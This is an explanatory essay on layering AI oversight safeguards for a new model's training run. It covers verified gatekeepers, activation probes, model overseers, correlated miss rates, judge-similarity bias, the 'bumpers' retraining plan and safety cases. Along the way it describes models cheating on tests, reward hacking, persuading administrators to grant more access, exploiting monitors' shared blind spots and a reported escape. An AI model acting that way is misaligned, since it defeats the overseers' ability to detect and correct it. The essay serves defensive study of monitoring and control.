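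Suppose the researchers start with a correct executable $k_0$ and have proved that the source code $c$ describes a correct compiler. Each new version is $k_{n+1} = k_n(c)$. If $k_n$ is correct, then $k_{n+1}$ behaves as $c$ specifies, so it is correct too. By induction, every later version is correct. The tainted compiler $t$ can never be one of these versions, because it adds a backdoor to the login program that isn't in the source. If N rewrites $c$ to make the compiler faster, it has to supply a new proof, so nobody has to trust N.

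The first executable, $k_0$, is still part of the trusted base, because a proof about its source code would not help if a tainted compiler had built it. CakeML is a verified compiler that can compile itself. Chlipala's challenge is to build one that also searches through huge numbers of programs in parallel, as a system that designs its own improvements would probably have to.

Even a correct compiler could leak secrets, because it can choose among many executables that all behave as the source code specifies. If several companies share a compiling service, the executable it chooses for one company, or the time it takes, could reveal something about another's confidential code. Chlipala suggests approving a set of safe, fully determined ways for the system to behave and letting it pick one, so that only its choice could surprise people.

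The induction works for compilers because "behaves as its source code specifies" is a complete and precise standard. Nobody has such a standard for a language model. Model N+1 is supposed to do things that model N can't, so the laboratory can't require the two to behave identically, and it has no precise definition of behaving at least as well as N. The laboratory can use this kind of chain for compilers, proof checkers and gatekeepers, and let each new model improve them, but it still has to rely on tests and judgement at every step for the models themselves.

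## Choosing and combining safeguards for one system

Before model N+1's training run starts, the engineers have a formally verified gatekeeper, a probe, and model N as an overseer. They still have to decide which hazards each safeguard should handle and estimate how much more protection all three provide together than the best one alone.

### Assigning N+1's hazards

For each hazard, the engineers can start by asking whether they can describe the forbidden action exactly without mentioning what it means or why N+1 did it. For example, N+1 must not edit files outside its permitted folders or send messages to anyone who isn't on a list. A program can check both rules by comparing values, so the engineers assign them to the gatekeeper.

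The gatekeeper's guarantee doesn't weaken as N+1 gets more capable, so it is worth restating hazards as rules that can be written in formal logic. For example, "N+1 must not write to the folder that holds the tests" is easy to formalize and prevents a large class of cheating, even though nobody can formalize "N+1 must not cheat on its tests."

N+1 might cheat without altering the tests, by storing the expected answers in its program or by guessing an answer and inventing a derivation for it. This kind of cheating suits a probe because it can happen thousands of times in a run and people can usually recognise it when they read an attempt.

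The remaining cases go to N, and people read a sample. In these cases, the reviewer must know what a colleague believes to judge whether a message misleads them, or what the code is for to judge whether a change to a permitted file contains a subtle fault.

The assignment also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A probe or an overseer detects harm, but prevents it only if the system holds the action until the check finishes. The engineers can restore an edited file an hour later, but they can't unsend a message that persuades an administrator to grant N+1 more access. The gatekeeper can't recognise such a message, but it can enforce the rule that no message to an administrator leaves without a recorded approval, so that N and a person can read it first.

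Security specialists also seem to value this kind of restriction. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what would most improve AI security. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The ranking isn't evidence that these methods work. The paper also discloses that one of its writers co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

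| | Verified program | Small monitor | Large overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every action that passes through it meets the specification | Error rates measured on labelled cases | Share of planted faults it catches |
| Trusted base | Specification, proof checker, compiler, hardware, and effect exclusivity | Labels, test cases that resemble the run, and activations that keep their meaning | The overseer's competence and honesty, and the choice of planted faults |
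| Cost | Mostly the time people spend on the specification; very little to run | Labelled examples and regular retraining; very little to run | A large model's reading time for every record, plus people for doubtful cases |
| Scope | Actions that an engineer can describe exactly | Behaviour that recurs and that people can label | Anything in the record, including what a message means |
| How failure shows | The checker rejects a bad proof at once, but a gap in the specification stays hidden until an action exploits it | False alarms come to light when people investigate them; misses leave no entry | A wrong approval looks like a right one until somebody reviews it again |

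### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the laboratory has three safeguards that can each stop a harmful action, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same action with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

Out of 10,000 harmful actions, 10 would get through.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful actions escape all three for a shared reason, such as a kind of deception that none of the designers thought of. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining actions. If those remaining errors are independent, the three together miss

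$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.10 - 0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 5.0\%$$

About 501 actions get through instead of 10, fifty times as many. Yet each safeguard, tested alone, would still have a 10% miss rate.

More generally, if $n$ safeguards each miss a share $m$ of harmful actions, and a share $s$ escapes all of them, then together they miss

$$P = s + (1-s)\left(\frac{m-s}{1-s}\right)^{n}$$

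Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term. With $s = 5\%$, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the 501 escapes to 500, while halving $s$ to 2.5% would reduce them to about 254. Even if only one harmful action in 200 escapes for a shared reason, the three safeguards miss 0.59% of harmful actions, almost six times the rate if their errors were independent. So once a laboratory has a few decent safeguards, it should usually put its effort into making them fail for different reasons.

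Miss rates multiply only if every safeguard checks every action and any one of them can block it. Many systems work differently to save money. Help Net Security reports that at OpenAI, small classifiers inspect the activations at every token and flag cases for automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. In a cascade like this, the second stage receives only what the first stage flags, plus any random sample. Without sampling, two stages that each independently miss 10% miss 19% together.

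Letting any one safeguard block an action also blocks more harmless actions. If each of the three has a false positive rate of 5%, and their false alarms are independent, together they block 14.3% of harmless actions. The laboratory could instead block an action only when at least two of the three flag it. If all their errors are independent, this reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.7% but raises the share of harmful actions missed from 0.1% to 2.8%. That may be a good trade for an ordinary code change. For a message that could give N+1 administrator access, the laboratory should let any one safeguard block it, despite the extra false alarms.

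These figures also hold only if harmful actions occur at random. A model that has learned what its monitors miss would choose its actions from the shared 5%, and the miss rate could then approach 100%.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Whether real models share their blind spots is a question that researchers can measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, so by chance they succeed or fail together on 82%. Error consistency compares the observed agreement $A_{\text{obs}}$ with this expected agreement $A_{\text{exp}}$:

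$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{obs}} - A_{\text{exp}}}{1 - A_{\text{exp}}}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 if the models' mistakes are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. In the invented example with a shared 5%, any two safeguards succeed or fail together on about 90.5% of harmful actions, compared with 82% if their failures were independent, so $\kappa$ is about 0.47. An engineer who compared only those two percentages might not notice how serious the overlap is.

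For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They then tested whether language-model judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to hard questions in 14 subjects, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their accuracy. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the similar models were often more accurate, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

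In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The bias also extended to similar models from other families, so a laboratory can't avoid it by only barring models from judging their own family. A likely cause is that a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it marks will accept the wrong answer, which is the shared miss from the arithmetic above.

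Similarity also mattered when one model trained another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two differed more, presumably because each had learned things the other hadn't. If the laboratory trains N+1 on N's labels, close similarity between the two could reduce how much N+1 gains, as well as reducing safety.

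The most worrying result is that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. People will depend more on AI overseers as models' mistakes become harder to find, and by then the overseers may be more likely to make the same mistakes as the models they oversee. The study's judges were models from 2024, though, and its tests used exam-style questions. The results give good reason to expect some overlap between the mistakes of N and N+1, but they can't be used to estimate how much there would be when N reads a transcript of N+1 deceiving a colleague.

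### Making the layers fail differently

Using different signals is the obvious way to reduce the overlap. The gatekeeper checks the action, the probe reads activations, and N reads the text. A message that convinces N may still come with activations that the probe has learned to associate with deception.

But safeguards that use different signals can still share a source of error. Suppose N considers a certain shortcut acceptable. If N labelled the probe's training examples, it will have labelled attempts that use the shortcut as honest, so the probe will learn to pass them. N will also approve those attempts when it reviews the transcripts. If N also drafted the gatekeeper's specification, it may have failed to prohibit the shortcut there, in which case one mistake by N would let the shortcut past all three safeguards.

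To find such links, the engineers can list everything N contributed to each layer. They can then divide the work differently. N can write the gatekeeper's code and proof, but people should write the specification. People and another company's model could label the probe's examples, leaving N to review the transcripts. This costs more than giving N every job. The engineers should still measure the overlap instead of assuming that using another company's model removes it.

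A proof and a judgement usually have less in common than two judgements do. The gatekeeper doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad action when it happens. It fails when the specification has a gap or the trusted base has a fault, and neither has much to do with what makes a message convincing. This is a reason to have a verified boundary even around hazards it can only partly contain, such as forged invoices.

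The layers may also depend on the same equipment. If N reviews N+1's work from stored records that N+1 can edit, neither N's review nor any later investigation can be trusted. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as accounts where data can be written once and never changed. The gatekeeper could enforce a similar rule by giving N+1 no action that changes a record.

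Finally, the engineers should give all the layers the same planted faults and count those that every layer misses. In a set of 100 faults, they would expect 0.1 such misses if errors were independent and about 5 with the shared 5%, so even a small test can distinguish the two cases. If the layers together catch all 100 faults, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 3% for faults of that kind.

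### Many checks and a way back

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, turns this reasoning into a plan for training a model. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a training method will work, so he proposes that developers concentrate on catching failures and trying again.

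Developers would train the model with ordinary methods and audit it at several points, using many largely independent checks in parallel, such as examining its internals or trying to provoke bad behaviour. When a check gives a warning, they look for the likely cause, go back to a point before the problem arose and resume with changed training. They repeat this until the warnings stop, and keep monitoring after release. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change plans. Bowman gives a limited early example in which tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed reward hacking on programming tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed it by adjusting the training.

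He thinks that no single check will be reliable enough, but that about half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous misalignment in an AI system of roughly human ability. That depends on the checks being as independent as he hopes. It also depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Suppose a share $\mu$ of training attempts produces a dangerous model, a dangerous model passes all the checks with probability $q$, and a safe one always passes. If the developers retrain until a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

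$$\frac{\mu q}{\mu q + (1 - \mu)}$$

If training goes wrong nine times in ten, the model that finally passes has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous when $q = 0.1\%$ and a 31% chance when $q = 5\%$. If training goes wrong only one time in ten, the chance is about 0.6% even when $q = 5\%$. The same checks can therefore be adequate for a training method that usually works but badly inadequate for one that usually fails. A laboratory that has needed many retries has some evidence that its method usually fails.

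The formula assumes that $q$ stays fixed, but Bowman warns that each round of fixing and retraining selects slightly for models that the checks miss. He thinks developers with excellent and varied checks might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of rounds could be too many if they have only two or three checks.

He also proposes testing all the checks together. A team that knows every check tries to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them all and still takes a harmful action in a simulation. If the team succeeds, the checks need improvement, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety because the team can try only a few of the possible misaligned models. N could help by producing many more variants, though they may all lack the kind of fault that N can't detect.

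Bowman supported his plan by observing that thorough testing could apparently have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment so far. That support is weaker now that Anthropic's audits have missed the severity of the misalignment behind its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. Better audits might have caught it, but the plan depends on the checks that developers actually run. Bowman expects the approach to stop working for systems that reason much better than people, and he hopes earlier AI systems will have helped find something better by then.

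### What is known of layers in use

AI companies already combine safeguards in this way. Bengio and colleagues call the strategy defence in depth, and illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They say that layering can protect much better than any one flawed safeguard, but that important evidence about how safeguards perform in the real world is missing. Models, safeguards and attacks change so quickly that researchers have little chance to collect data under realistic conditions.

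One of the few figures they give is for prompt injection attacks. By the second half of 2025, attackers who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time. If the ten tries were independent, each would have had about a 6.7% chance of success, since $0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts therefore offers little protection against an opponent who can keep trying, and an agent in training acts far more than ten times.

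In November 2026, OpenAI described four layers of protection for its own models: alignment training, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI has less evidence that a model is aligned, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. After release, when the model has more access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI says the break-in at Hugging Face showed that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

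OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September 2026 escape after another layer had failed to prevent it. This is only one case, and developers learn only about failures that some layer or outsider detects. They therefore can't tell from records of past incidents how often all the layers fail together.

### A safety case for N+1's training run

Before starting the run, the engineers might have to defend their whole arrangement in a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Anthropic sketched some safety cases for AI in 2024 and noted that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably impossible, but that a case should still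 give a clear, checkable argument, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extended the idea from deployment to training. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power don't face. By November the company had introduced its own safety cases.

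The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should have AI agents and people review the training data. They should also set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block the run if the model exceeds them. After analysing whether it is safe, they should use models from partway through the run to attack the sandbox. A live monitoring system should be able to alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that developers should also record dissents in writing, get approval from senior leaders, be able to roll a model back and give an account of the remaining risk.

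For N+1, such a case might look like this invented outline:

| Claim | Evidence | What N could supply | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward cheating | Known hacks fail on the repaired tasks, and honest solutions pass | Reviews and repairs of tasks | A sample of the reviews, and attacks on the repairs by another model |
| N+1 can act only through the gatekeeper | The proof, and failed attempts to escape the sandbox | The program, the proof and many of the attacks | The specification and a list of everything in the trusted base |
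| The monitors would notice serious misconduct | Planted faults that every layer missed, counted again at each checkpoint | Reviews of transcripts, and some of the planted faults | Faults that N had no part in choosing, and labels for the test |
| Somebody can stop the run and undo it | A timed drill, including a return to an earlier checkpoint | Scripts for the drill | Staff on call with the authority to stop the run |
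| The remaining risk is acceptable | A list of ways the other claims could be wrong | Objections to the draft | The decision |

N can do much of the work for the first four claims, but if it wrote the whole case, every row would rely on its judgement. The laboratory could instead ask N to argue against the draft, since people can check its objections more easily than its assurances.

Three layers of safeguards fail together only if all of them miss, so a shared fault can make failure much more likely. A safety case fails if any necessary claim is false, so the risk can be substantial even when each claim looks fairly safe. If each of the five claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 23% if they are independent. It can't exceed 25% however they are related, so shared faults add little to the risk.

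Some claims also depend on others. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes four claims that the research organisation Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess inside OpenAI. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is weak without the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is good evidence only if subversion would have been detected. The fourth has become harder to support as models write shorter and less informative reasoning.

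Six people from Apollo will work on this for four months and publish two reports, while three other organisations assess other matters. Outside assessors can reduce the risk that the laboratory's staff and its models share the same wrong assumption. However, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and thezvi points out that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

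thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his doubts is that a list of remaining risks covers only what somebody thought of. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The laboratory could easily adopt that rule for N+1, because the gatekeeper can record every request it refuses. Most refusals will probably come from mistakes, such as a mistyped folder name. But if N+1 keeps requesting files just outside its permitted folders, the engineers have a reason to pause the run while every safeguard is still working.
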